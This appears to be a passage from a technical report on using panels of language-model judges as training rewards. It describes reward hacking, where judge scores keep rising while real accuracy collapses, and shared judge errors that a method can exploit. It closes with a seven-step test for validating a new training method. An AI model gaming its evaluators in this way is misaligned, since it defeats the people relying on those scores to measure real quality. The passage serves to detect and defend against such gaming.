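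Newer experiments with language-model judges gave similar results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from other models' evaluations of its solutions, without an answer key. An ensemble of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it did with one. With the ensemble, accuracy on GSM8K improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

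The five-judge majority vote left models unable to name most of the former capitals they could name before. It failed because the judges often made the same mistakes. Yue and Vance compared four of the judges and found that when one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the variance of a panel's average error is a single judge's variance divided by the number of independent judges to which the panel is equivalent. For Kohli's nine judges that number was 2.18, so averaging leaves 46% of the variance. Nobody has measured whether the same reduction applies to biases toward whole methods. If it does, then in a late round with no noise and standard deviations of 0.3 for quality and 0.5 for bias, a panel would raise the winner's real gain from 0.39 to 0.50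 and cut the part due to bias from 1.08 to 0.64. More than half of the winner's apparent lead would still come from bias.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much quality a search can lose by picking the panel's favorite among $K$ candidates instead of the best one. The bound grows only with the square root of $\log K$, so going from 10 candidates to 100 raises it by 41%. But it assumes that extreme errors are rare and that the spread of the judges' errors stays within the same limit as the search adapts to earlier scores. Those assumptions fail if a method finds an exploit.

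An error that all the judges on a panel share produces no disagreement, so checking for disagreement is not a reliable way to find errors. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality. A single stronger judge is a poor choice because random errors in its scores can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem, and they recommend measures of different kinds, such as a program that checks answers and a held-out judge.

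A panel of judges, preferably from different model families, is therefore worth using if the team can afford it. If the judges agree that a new method is better, that result still needs confirmation from outside the panel.

### A test for choosing between two training methods

Suppose a search produces a new method, B, that outscores the current method, A. The following test combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues and of Afrin and Shihab with the earlier results on noise and selection. Nobody has validated the combined test.

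1. **Write down the decision rule before training.** State what quality means for this model and how large a gain would justify switching. List the features to track, including at least length, formatting, stated confidence, agreement with users' mistaken beliefs and refusals. Choose a held-out evaluator, meaning a test or judge that played no part in the search.

2. **Train both methods again.** Use at least four random seeds each and give both methods the same amount of tuning. Start from the model that the team will actually use. If the winning method will later train other models, repeat the runs from a second starting model of a different family.

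3. **Collect new answers.** Have every trained model, and the untrained starting model, answer prompts that the search never used. These are the optimized outputs, and all later steps use them.

4. **Score the answers with the judge.** Use one version of the judge for everything, in random order and without earlier scores in the prompt. Calculate the result with and without each correction. Then measure the judge's reliance on the corrected features again, comparing answers to the same prompt. If it has returned, the correction doesn't apply to these models.

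5. **Measure quality in two independent ways.** Run tests with verifiable answers, including some that require free-form answers, since multiple-choice questions missed the damage in the Llama experiment. Also have people compare A's and B's answers without knowing which is which, with enough time and reference material to check facts. If people prefer B 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it. A 55% preference takes about 800.

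6. **Compare the tracked features.** For each one, set the difference between A and B against the variation between seeds of the same method. Read a sample of the answers on which the judge and the human raters disagree most, because they may reveal a feature that was not on the list.

7. **Decide.** If B is better on the independent measures and no unwanted feature has changed, adopt it. If B is better but, say, more confident, decide whether the gain is worth that change, and add the feature to the list for later rounds. If only the judge prefers B, keep A. When a correction seems to have caused the problem, try it at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength before giving it up.

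The team should not give the held-out evaluator's results to the proposer. Once the search uses them to choose its next method, they become part of the score it optimizes, and the team needs a new evaluator for the next decision.
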